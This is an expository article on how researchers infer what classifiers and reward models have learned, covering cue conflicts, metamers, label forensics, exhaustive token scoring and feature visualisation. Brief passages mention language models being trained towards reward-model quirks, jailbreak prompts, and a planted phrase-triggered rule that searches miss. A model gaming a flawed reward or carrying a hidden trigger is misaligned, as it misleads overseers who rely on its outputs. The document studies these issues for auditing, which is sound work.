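# Inferring what a classifier has learned about the world from its outputs

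## What a classifier outputs and what it would mean for it to model the world

A classifier is a neural network that maps an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, to one of a fixed set of labels. Training adjusts the network until its labels match those that people have given to a collection of examples, but this match doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers. To learn whether those answers depend on a model of the world, and what that model contains, researchers have tested networks with specially designed inputs, looked for explanations of single outputs, examined the hidden layers directly, and built networks that output more than a label.

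A small experiment shows why this is difficult. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained two networks to tell stars from moons, using 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of its image, and every moon was in one of the other two quarters. Both networks learned to label all the training images correctly. The researchers then tested them on new images in which the shapes could be anywhere. One network was fully connected, meaning that each unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer, and its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance. The other was convolutional, meaning that it runs the same small filters over the whole image and averages the results, and its accuracy stayed at 100%.

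So the fully connected network had learned where the shapes lay, and the convolutional one had learned something else. Geirhos and colleagues list three rules that solve the original task: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The new images changed only the position, so a network that counted white pixels would have passed that test too. The two networks agreed on the labels of all 4,000 images but had learned different things about them, and the test that separated them didn't show whether the convolutional network used shape or pixel count.

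### From pixels to a hard label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, called the input. For the stars and moons, the list has 40,000 entries, one for each pixel. The fully connected network computes 1,024 different weighted sums of these entries and replaces the negative sums with zero. The resulting 1,024 numbers make up a hidden layer, called "hidden" only because it lies between input and output. Later layers repeat the operation on the numbers from the layer before. The numbers in a hidden layer for a given input are the network's representation of that input.

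The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the logits are 3 for "star" and 1 for "moon", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A system that returns a hard label then reports only "star".

The softmax step loses only a constant added to every logit, which cancels in the division. Logits of 103 and 101 would therefore give the same 0.88 and 0.12 as logits of 3 and 1. Reducing the output to a hard label loses much more. Logits of 3 and 1 give "star", and so do logits of 30 and −5, so someone who receives only the label can't tell a fairly close call from near certainty.

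### Encoders, heads and the classifiers inside language models

We can split such a network at any hidden layer into an encoder, which computes the representation, and a head, which turns the representation into outputs. People usually split it just before the last layer, so that the head is a single matrix multiplication and the encoder is everything else. The choice of layer matters because a fact about the world that is easy to read from one layer may be hard to read from another.

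Language models have the same structure. They work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step they compute a logit for every token that could come next, so the vocabulary is the set of labels. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) observes that people have not traditionally thought of language models as classifiers, even though most of them learn essentially by token classification. To write a sentence, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the classifier again.

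The number of classes is unusually large. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, choose among 201,088 tokens, according to a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). The head of Google's Gemma 2 is a matrix that maps 4,608 hidden numbers to 256,000 scores, according to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). There is also often no single right label, unlike with the stars and moons. The same words can precede different tokens in different documents, so a well-trained model has to spread its probability over several tokens.

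A reward model is a scorer with one output. Developers use it to train a language model towards answers that people prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the usual construction, in which a small head attached to a language model turns its final representation into a single number. The reward model outputs a number rather than a choice among labels, but it is trained on pairs of answers. It scores both, and the probability that people prefer the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is softmax with two classes. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

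### A definition of a world model

People who argue about whether a network "understands" stars, reviews or human preferences tend to mean different things by the word. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report watching a number of these arguments and offer a definition that experimenters can test.

They begin with a world, W, which can be anything observable. An observation function, α, maps a state of the world to an input in a space X. The network maps X to an output space Y. Splitting the network at a hidden layer gives an encoder, f₁, which maps inputs in X to representations in Z, and a head, f₂, which maps those representations to Y. The pieces for two of their cases are as follows.

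| Symbol | Role | Handwritten digits | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | world | people drawing digits with pen and paper | reviewers and their feelings |
| α | observation | photographing and digitising the drawings | writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | input | 784 pixel values | text of a review |
| Z | representation | numbers in a hidden layer | activations of the network's neurons |
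| Y | output | ten confidences, one per digit | the next character |
| M | candidate world model | the digit the writer intended | the writer's sentiment |

A world model is then a space M with two maps into it. The map φ takes each state of the world to a simplified description in M, and the map g takes the network's representation to M. For every state w of the world, the maps must satisfy g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w). This means that observing the world (α), running the encoder (f₁) and applying g must give the same result as describing the world directly with φ. Real networks never satisfy this exactly, so in practice the two sides need only agree closely, and a loose fit is evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour.

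As it stands, this definition is far too easy to satisfy. For any g, we can define φ as the result of the whole chain, so every network has a world model of something. A very complicated g may also compute the property itself, in which case its success shows only that the input contained the information and the encoder did not destroy it. Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes of simple functions that the experimenter has fixed beforehand. The usual choice for g is a linear function, a weighted sum of the hidden numbers. This is also the usual form of a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden layer. Choosing a class for φ is harder, since nobody can write down a formula for people drawing with pens. Li and colleagues settle for descriptions that a person can understand, often judgements by human labellers, and admit that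 this class is vague.

The digit classifier shows that the formula isn't necessary. Nobody has a mathematical description of the writers, the pens or the camera, but we know that each writer was trying to draw one of ten digits. Let M be the intended digit. The map φ is simple, because we can find M by asking the writer. The map g is also simple, because the last layer of a well-trained classifier finds the digit by taking weighted sums of the representation. So the classifier has a world model, but an uninteresting one, since M is just the label that people trained it to give.

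*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It assumes that hidden variables generate the data, and a representation learns the world model only if it recovers those variables up to a simple transformation. A digit classifier would have to recover everything that varied between drawings, including the slant and thickness of the stroke as well as the digit. The definition of Li and colleagues requires only a single aspect of the world, so a world model is easier to find and more depends on the extra conditions.

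### Learned, emergent and causal world models

A world model counts as learned if no equally simple function could read M straight from the input. A linear probe of a hidden layer would easily find the amount of ink in a handwritten digit, but ink is just the sum of the 784 pixel values, so a linear function could read it from the input before any training. In the stars and moons example, the position rule is the sign of a weighted sum, with a weight of +1 for every pixel in the two star quarters and −1 for every other pixel. The white-pixel count is also a sum. Of the three rules, only recognising a shape at any position and size needs more than a weighted sum of pixels. The fully connected network thus reached 100% with a model of its world that does not count as learned.

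The same doubt applies to more impressive findings. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the hidden layers of language models contain linear representations of where places are and when events happened. Li and colleagues reply that statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of such things, so one would have to show that the network added something. The comparison is also unfair if the hidden layer is much larger than the input, because a linear function on the hidden layer then has many more weights. To correct for this, they borrow a control from earlier work on probes and replace the trained encoder with a random one of the same dimensions. If a simple function finds M there as well, finding M in the trained encoder can't be credited to training.

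The next condition is that the world model is emergent, meaning that no simple function can compute M from the network's output. (Elsewhere in the field, "emergent" often describes an ability that appears suddenly during training.) The intended digit fails this condition because the output already gives it. Sentiment would also fail in a network built to classify sentiment, but it passes in the network behind the product-review column. Alec Radford and colleagues trained that network in 2017 only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose value tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

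A hidden layer can contain a fact that has no effect on the output. For example, half of the layer could hold a perfect world model while the head takes input only from the other half. If the layer has enough numbers, some linear function of them will probably match some simple fact by chance. A causal world model is one on which the output depends. Formally, some aspect A of the output must vary and be computable from M alone. We can test this with an intervention, a deliberate change to the hidden layer. Radford's team held the sentiment neuron at one value while the network generated text and got negative text, then got positive text with another value. Here M is the reviewer's mood and A is the tone of the text.

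The next character also depends on spelling, grammar and the product under review, so mood alone does not determine it. If M did determine the entire output, the world model would be causally complete. Li and colleagues expect to find this in artificial tasks, such as networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), and doubt that anyone will ever find it in ChatGPT. How hard completeness is to achieve also depends on what counts as the output. The digit that g reads from the last layer of a digit classifier determines the entire output if the network returns only a hard label, but not if it returns its ten confidences, because a neat seven and a sloppy seven receive different scores.

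Last, a world model may be local, meaning that it holds for only part of the world. A 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found that a language model tuned on descriptions of a small, constrained domain kept track of that domain's state in its hidden layers, but there was no evidence that this tracking helped with other kinds of text. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models may be the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems. Locality also matters for the stars and moons, because "is a star" and "lies top right or bottom left" are true of exactly the same training images, so a function g that reads one also reads the other. The question of which one the network models has no answer until W includes images where only one of them is true.

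### What a bare label does to the emergence condition

The emergence condition is easy to meet when a classifier outputs only a hard label. A function of the output can take no more values than there are labels (ten for digits, two for stars and moons), so it cannot recover any property that varies among inputs with the same label. For a handwritten seven, such properties include whether the writer was left-handed, how hard the writer pressed, and whether the pen was running dry. If a simple function of the hidden layer gives any of these, the condition is met.

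A language model may have thousands of hidden numbers in its final layer and hundreds of thousands of logits. If the head's matrix does not collapse any direction of the final representation, a linear function can recover that representation from the logits. Anything a linear probe finds in the final layer can then also be read linearly from the output, so it cannot be emergent, and one has to look for emergence in earlier layers. The same finding in a network with the same encoder would count as emergent if the system printed only its top token, so emergence depends partly on how much of the output the designers expose.

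The condition is easiest to meet when a classifier outputs only labels, but in that case it is nearly useless to an outside observer. Someone who sees only the labels can confirm that handedness is not among them, but cannot tell whether Z represents it, because a network that represents handedness and one that does not may give the same label to every seven. Richer outputs do not necessarily settle the question either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two-layer linear networks with very different hidden layers can compute the same input-output function.

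Li and colleagues intend this consequence. They give the example of a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program makes no mistakes, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. On their account, whether a network has a world model depends on its internals, and its outputs can at best be evidence of one.

### The other sense of "world model"

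In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by collecting rewards, "world model" instead means a model that predicts what happens next. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the environment's state at time t as sₜ and the agent's action as aₜ. The next state follows a probability distribution that depends on both. A model of that distribution lets an agent try out actions in simulation before taking them. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term. A recent example is Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which simulates an interactive world in real time, with sound (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, October 2026). Zhu reasonably calls the meaning of the phrase "surprisingly ambiguous".

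A network can have a world model in one sense but not the other. A digit classifier that represents the slant of the handwriting has a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues, who leave actions and their effects to future work, but it doesn't predict what the writer will do next. A simulator's hidden layers, meanwhile, may or may not contain an M that a simple function can read. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), for example, the internal states learned by Dreamer, a system that plans by simulating the future, need not have any explicit meaning in causal or human terms.

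*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals, including goals that take many steps, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's choices alone. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary classifiers, because it relies on behaviour across many goals in an environment that responds to the agent's actions. Such a classifier has one task, and its answer has no effect on the next image.

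### Why past accuracy is not enough

Which picture a network has formed matters in practice because it determines what the network does with inputs unlike those in its test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to predict pneumonia largely from the share of patients who had it there. This worked reasonably well on scans from the original hospitals, but the resulting accuracy figure would have misled a doctor elsewhere who relied on it.

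This problem is worse for reward models. As Lambert explains, developers use their scores as the target when training a language model, so the language model shifts towards answers that score highly. Those answers may differ considerably from the ones people compared when the reward model was trained. If the reward model learned to prefer long answers where people preferred careful ones, it could predict the original comparisons very well, and training on its scores would still make the language model's answers longer.

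## The view that well-chosen inputs are enough

A developer who suspects that a reward model scores long answers above careful ones can check without looking inside it, by giving it a short careful answer and a long careless one to the same prompt and comparing the scores. Some researchers study every classifier this way, much as psychologists study infants and animals, which can't explain what they see but do respond to it. On this view, the skill lies in choosing inputs that make even a bare label informative.

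The argument for this view is that what a classifier has learned matters to people only through its answers. The pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for example, could do harm only through the labels it gave. If two networks would give the same label to every possible scan, differences between their hidden layers cannot affect a patient. Li and colleagues deny that a lookup table has a world model, however good its answers are, but an experimenter can accept their use of the term and still try to predict what the table will return. Nobody can try every scan, so the experimenter looks for a rule, such as "goes by the hospital", that predicts the answers to untried scans, and tests it on scans for which rival rules predict different answers. These tests often need only black-box access, which may be all an outsider gets, and for some networks enough labels even reveal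 the weights.

### One conflicting image

In an image benchmark called HappyFaces, each picture shows a face with a word written across it. Every smiling face in the labelled training set carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face the word SAD, so a network could get every label right by using either the face or the word. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not show which one it uses, but testing it on a smiling face marked SAD would. An answer of "happy" means the network used the face, and "sad" means it used the word.

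Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence from such a picture is. Suppose that networks sometimes make mistakes, so that a network that reads the face answers "happy" to this picture 95% of the time and one that reads the word does so 5% of the time. An answer of "happy" then multiplies the odds that the network reads the face rather than the word by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a second independent picture with the same result raises the factor to 361. Even ten thousand pictures from the training set would leave the odds unchanged, because both rules predict the same answers to them. In principle, *n* yes-or-no answers can separate up to 2ⁿ hypotheses, so twenty ideal questions could identify one rule among a million.

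However, the conflicting picture can only help decide between the two rules being compared. Suppose a network answers "happy" whenever it finds either a smile or the word HAPPY. It calls the smiling face marked SAD happy, just as a face-reader would. A tester who stops there will wrongly conclude, with odds of 19 to 1, that the network is a face-reader. Also testing an unsmiling face marked HAPPY can reveal the unlisted rule, because the network will call that face happy and a face-reader would call it sad.

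### Shape against texture

The same design produced one of the best-known findings about image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, recognise a cat by its shape or by its fur. Ordinary photographs can't be used to test this, since cats have both. The researchers took 160 pictures of objects from 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks under test classified correctly. They then used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to combine these into 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin.

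People and networks then assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1%, so when its answer matched one of the two, it matched the texture nearly four times out of five. The researchers then retrained the same architecture on a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and shape bias rose to 81%.

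Many ordinary image classifiers still rely more on texture than on shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) put the typical shape-bias score at 20 to 40%, whatever the architecture or the amount of training data. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that standard vision encoders rely mainly on texture, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, score higher. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured 52.9 to 73.8% for the models of that time. They could also move a model's score between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt, with little effect on accuracy, so we can say which cue such a model uses only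 for a given prompt.

The highest scores, 90 to 94% depending on the training data, come from a ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues trained to mimic human visual development. The training images started out blurred, faint and almost colourless, roughly as a newborn sees, and became clearer in step with human development up to the age of 25.

Researchers now dispute how much any of these scores reveals about what a network relies on, largely because of the test images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer copies pieces of outline along with the texture, and applies the texture to the background as well as the object. The people in the 2018 experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape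 Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), just masking the background texture raises an ordinary network's shape bias about as much as stylised training does.

The ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The low figures are the realistic ones, because when Kim and colleagues let ordinary ImageNet networks choose among all their classes instead of a short list, the networks named the right shape in 4% of the images and the right texture in 21%. They then made a new set of images with clean shapes and textures that people and networks recognise more easily. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49, or almost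 no preference, on the new ones.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away the texture, and 83% after they cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up small shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

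These results are compatible with those of 2018. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and still do well without texture when they agree. But the original test considered only shape and texture, so it could not show whether networks were using small pieces of outline. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Ali Kayyam, compares conflict tests with removal tests on the same simple images and reports that standard convolutional networks do favor texture over global shape when the two conflict. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, the slides for that paper, Kayyam (2026) attributes this to the architecture and expects that no amount of data will change it.

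That is hard to reconcile with a ResNet-50 that scores 94%, unless shape bias can rise without any ability to recognise global shape. Some evidence suggests it can. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, which has a high shape bias, found 14% of the shapes, while an ordinary ResNet-50 found 9% and their own network found 36%. Large vision-language models of the time also did poorly, with Llama 4 Scout finding 12%, GPT-4o 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that such models struggled with abstract shapes that don't belong to any familiar class.

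### Controversial stimuli, metamers and unchanged labels

To design a cue conflict, a tester must be able to name both cues. If the rival hypotheses exist as working models, a computer can search for the conflicts instead. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte did this in 2020 to find out which of several networks best matched human vision. They worked with handwritten digits and small photographs. For two networks, A and B, and two classes, say 3 and 7, they started with noise and adjusted the pixels so that A would classify the image as a 3 and B would classify it as a 7. They maximised the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 3, one minus A's probability for 7, B's probability for 7, and one minus B's probability for 3. An image scores well only if all four are high, so each network must give its own class a high probability and the other network's class a low one.

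Golan and colleagues call the results controversial stimuli. When people judge such an image, they can agree with at most one of the networks. The networks that best predicted the human judgements also model how the images themselves are distributed, though none predicted the judgements fully. The researchers could differentiate through the networks but could only ask the people for answers, so the people were the black box. The same method can be applied to a classifier behind an interface. An auditor could train one model to read words and another to read faces, search for an image on which the two disagree, and submit it to the classifier.

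Metamers show which differences a network ignores. In the study of colour, metamers are lights that look the same although their physical make-up differs. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) took a natural image or sound, recorded the numbers it produced in one layer of a network, and then adjusted a noise signal until it produced nearly the same numbers. From that layer on, the network treats the two alike. When the researchers matched a late layer, people often could not recognise the result. Networks with different training often failed to recognise one another's metamers, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not something the task requires it to ignore. Changes to training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the network did.

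Metamers offer only qualified support for the view that inputs are enough, because making them requires white-box access to match the activations of a hidden layer. A critic could also fairly ask why it matters that a network classifies some static as a cat if no camera will ever record that static. The best reply is that the network's "cat" category evidently includes much besides cats, which ordinary test photographs would never have shown.

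Invariance-based adversarial examples stay closer to real inputs. The more familiar adversarial examples change a classifier's output but not the true class. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study changes that alter the true class but not the output. Given an input x, they look for an x* with G(x*) = G(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), where G is the classifier's output and O is the answer a person would give.

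In one of their examples, a classifier must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, in 500 dimensions. A classifier that ignores ten of the coordinates still gets nearly everything right on test data. But changing only those ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, and the classifier's label cannot change.

One procedure for altering handwritten digits doesn't use the classifier. It starts from an image, say of an 8, and searches the training set for the most similar image of another digit, such as a 3, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then groups the pixels where the two images differ and copies over only the groups needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Human judges agreed that the digit had changed in 55 of 100 cases. On those images, an ordinary network's labels matched the judges' 54% of the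 time. A network trained to resist changes to a few pixels matched them only 38% of the time, apparently because it had learned to ignore changes that matter along with those that don't. However, one of the other robust networks reached 58%.

### Recovering a label's meaning in words

All these designs assume the auditor has some idea of what the labels mean. But an auditor may face an undocumented text classifier that returns only "0" or "1". In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to work out what each label stands for from hard labels alone. Their procedure has four steps.

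1. Go through WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and have a language model write a sentence for each word. Submit the sentences and sort them by the label that comes back. For labels that rarely come up, add paraphrases, sentences about related words, and examples from a collection of harmful text.
2. Convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Add random noise and convert the result back into a sentence. Find the largest amount of noise at which, say, 70% of the new sentences still get the same label. This is the sentence's radius.
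3. Keep the sentences that have a large radius, lie near the centre of their own label's sentences and lie far from the centres of the others.
4. Ask a language model for short descriptions of what the remaining sentences have in common, and use another model to check how many of the sentences imply each description.

Du and colleagues tried this on five classifiers. When they generated new sentences from the region they had found for a label, the classifier returned that label 92.24% of the time on average. The rate was 96.0% for a spam detector and 86.6% for a five-grade sentiment classifier. The descriptions matched the real labels almost one to one for an emotion classifier, but were much worse for a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to talk a language model out of its safety rules. The procedure produced "fulfillment, prerequisites" for the jailbreak label and "brightness,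 cleanliness" for legitimate messages in the spam detector, and neither description suggests what the system is for.

The 92% is a weaker result than it sounds, because it measures whether sentences keep their label, and they can do that even when their description fails to capture what the classifier has learned. The experiments also don't compare the method with any other, so it is hard to tell how much the elaborate sampling adds beyond reading the sentences from the first step.

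The researchers also applied the procedure to an undocumented two-label classifier from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and concluded that it separates negative from positive sentiment. The example sentences support this, but the numerical check is less decisive, because label 0 had a similarity of 0.36 to "very negative" in a known sentiment classifier and 0.31 to the legitimate-message label of the spam detector.

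*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turns the search into a loop for image classifiers that reveal their probabilities. A text-to-image model generates an image from the prompt "a picture of a random object", and the classifier returns its probability for the class under study. A program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and selects a preset instruction, such as to keep going with small changes or to try another subject. One language-model agent turns the instruction into a criticism of the prompt, another rewrites the prompt, and the loop repeats. Whenever a prompt does well, the program also generates an image from each of its words alone. The five words whose images get the highest probabilities become the description of the class.

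The table shows how close these words came to the true names of 30 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a network that relates all patches of an image to one another. CLIPDissect, WWW and DEXTER are earlier methods that need more access.

| Method | What it needs | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
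| DEXTER | weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random words | nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX had less access than any of its rivals, but it came second on one network and first on the other. It did less well when Carnemolla and colleagues matched the words against real photographs of each class, scoring 0.56 and 0.43 compared with 0.66 and 0.63 for WWW.

Similarity to the class name is an odd target for an audit. ResNet-50's snorkel class often responds to water, waves and sea animals, and the vision transformer's space bar class responds to typing scenes with no space bar in view. Words that correctly describe these responses lower the similarity score. The classifier also computes each probability from a picture, not a word. If the image model puts huskies into its picture of "snow", a high probability for "snow" may be due to the huskies.

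A test on biased classifiers gives a better idea of how useful the words are. In the Waterbirds data set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Ordinary training yields 62.6% accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst. UNBOX produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, and retraining with groups formed from its words raised that accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 89.9% for retraining with the true groups. Starting from "a picture of a bird" helped the search, though, and the retraining used the original training images, which an outsider would not have.

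The method fails when the classifier's cue is hard to put into words. ImageNet's howler monkeys mostly sit in dense foliage, and the class depends on patterns of leaf and fur, so changing the wording barely changes the probability and gives the search little direction. The method is also slow. A round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a difficult class that reaches the limit of 1,000 rounds takes just over four hours. The search also needs the classifier's probabilities, because with hard labels it would get no signal until a picture received the target label.

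### Scoring every possible word

Because a reward model outputs a single number, it suits a more brute-force approach. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers each, and those built on Gemma scored about 256,000.

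Two models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. One gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and "wonder", and to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Its lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence. The other model scored "freedom" highly, and its lowest-ranked tokens were mostly fragments of computer code, but the second-lowest was "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups occur mainly in training answers that raters rejected as unsafe. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

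They then used a prompt that asked for the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The second ranking was therefore not the reverse of the first, as it would be if a reward model simply ordered words from good to bad. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word is, this still held in two, five or eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt.

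The method's weakness is that it can test only very short answers exhaustively. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows over 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers the researchers had to use a search guided by the model's gradients, which requires white-box access. One-word answers are also unusual for models trained to compare whole replies, and a low score for a single word doesn't establish how the model would treat a paragraph containing it.

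### The rival hypothesis nobody thought of

The main objection to this view is that an experiment can separate only hypotheses that predict different answers to its inputs, and somebody has to think of those hypotheses first. In the debate over texture, the original images set whole shapes against textures, and researchers needed further experiments with a different design to show how much networks depend on small pieces of outline. Similarly, moving the stars and moons around ruled out position but not the white-pixel count.

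Exhaustive search is the most complete answer where it is possible. Nobody had to suspect that a reward model scored "sonder" high or "homosexuals" low, because the ranking included both words. But a person still had to choose the prompt and notice those words among more than a hundred thousand others. UNBOX doesn't need a list of things to test for either, but it can find only what its image model can generate and its language models can describe.

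Another approach is to generate the rival rules from the training data. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreate an apocryphal story about a military network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather. They trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. It separated these perfectly but failed on pictures without the bias. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that fit the same labels in a different way, and picked out the unlabelled images on which the two disagreed most. From two such images, a person could see that one classifier relied on brightness and the other on tanks. The post gives no technical details, so it is impossible to judge how well the method would work on a less obvious pair of rules.

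HappyFaces turns this task into a benchmark. An algorithm receives labelled pictures, in which word and face always agree, and unlabelled ones, in which they sometimes conflict. It has to return two classifiers, one for words and one for faces, without being told that these are the relevant features. A person can then identify the intended classifier by labelling a single conflicting picture. The task gets harder as fewer of the unlabelled pictures conflict. DivDis, a method that looks for classifiers that agree on the labelled data and differ elsewhere, works best when about half the unlabelled pictures conflict. Mostly random behaviour can score 75%, so only scores above that are good evidence that a method works.

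With this method, the tester doesn't have to imagine the rival rule, provided that the unlabelled data contain inputs on which the rules disagree and the algorithm returns enough classifiers. HappyFaces requires two classifiers because its designers put in two cues, but real data sets don't come with a known number of cues. The algorithm finds rules that are consistent with the training data. To learn which of them a particular network follows, someone still has to give that network the inputs on which the rules disagree and look at its labels.

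Tests with planted flaws give some idea of how often such searches succeed. Rules that rarely apply are the hardest for any of these searches to find. If a text classifier changes its answer only when one particular phrase occurs, it labels every other sentence as it would have without that rule, so a search that never produces the phrase can't detect the rule.

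## The view that explanations of single outputs show what was learned

To find out whether a network uses the face or the word to classify pictures in HappyFaces, an experimenter needs a picture in which the two conflict. Explanation methods aim to answer the same question from an ordinary training picture, one with a smile and the word HAPPY, by working out how much each pixel contributed to the answer. If the pixels that contributed most are on the letters, the network uses the word. The experimenter doesn't have to suspect this in advance, as they would to design a test for it.

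The argument for this view is that someone with white-box access can see every step of a network's calculation. They can trace a logit back through the layers to the pixels, or adjust the pixels to maximise the logit for a class. Both methods produce a picture, so a person who knows what a wolf is can judge whether the network has learned to recognise wolves or something that usually appears with them.

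### Building the highest-scoring image

Class visualisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) look for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit for class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ controls how strongly the second term discourages extreme pixels. They start from an image of zeros and compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the whole expression would rise with each pixel. They then move every pixel a small step in the direction of its gradient and repeat. In symbols, each step is I ← I + η(∂S_c/∂I − 2λI), where η is the step size. This procedure, gradient ascent, finds an image that no small change can improve, though a very different image might score higher. It also works for a single unit in a hidden layer,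 with the unit's activation in place of the logit, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out.

Simonyan and colleagues maximise a class's logit rather than its probability because the probability can rise just because another class's logit falls. For example, if the logits are 3 for "star" and 1 for "moon", lowering the moon logit to −5 raises the probability of "star" from 0.88 to above 0.999, although the image has only become less like a moon.

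In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used the method to check whether networks had learned the right features. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but with a muscular arm attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. An accuracy test on similar photographs would not have revealed this, because those photographs would also have included the arm.

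However, the images don't show how much the network depends on the arm. It might recognise a dumbbell on a rack but give a higher score when there is also an arm. To find out, one would have to test it on images of dumbbells on racks.

### What the prior contributes

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that raising the score alone did not work very well. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that this usually produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns to which the network responds strongly. Researchers therefore add a prior, a preference for images that share some property with natural ones. The term λ‖I‖² is a weak prior. Mordvintsev's team required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. Others blur the image at each step, which also removes real edges, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only patterns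 that survive these changes can raise the score.

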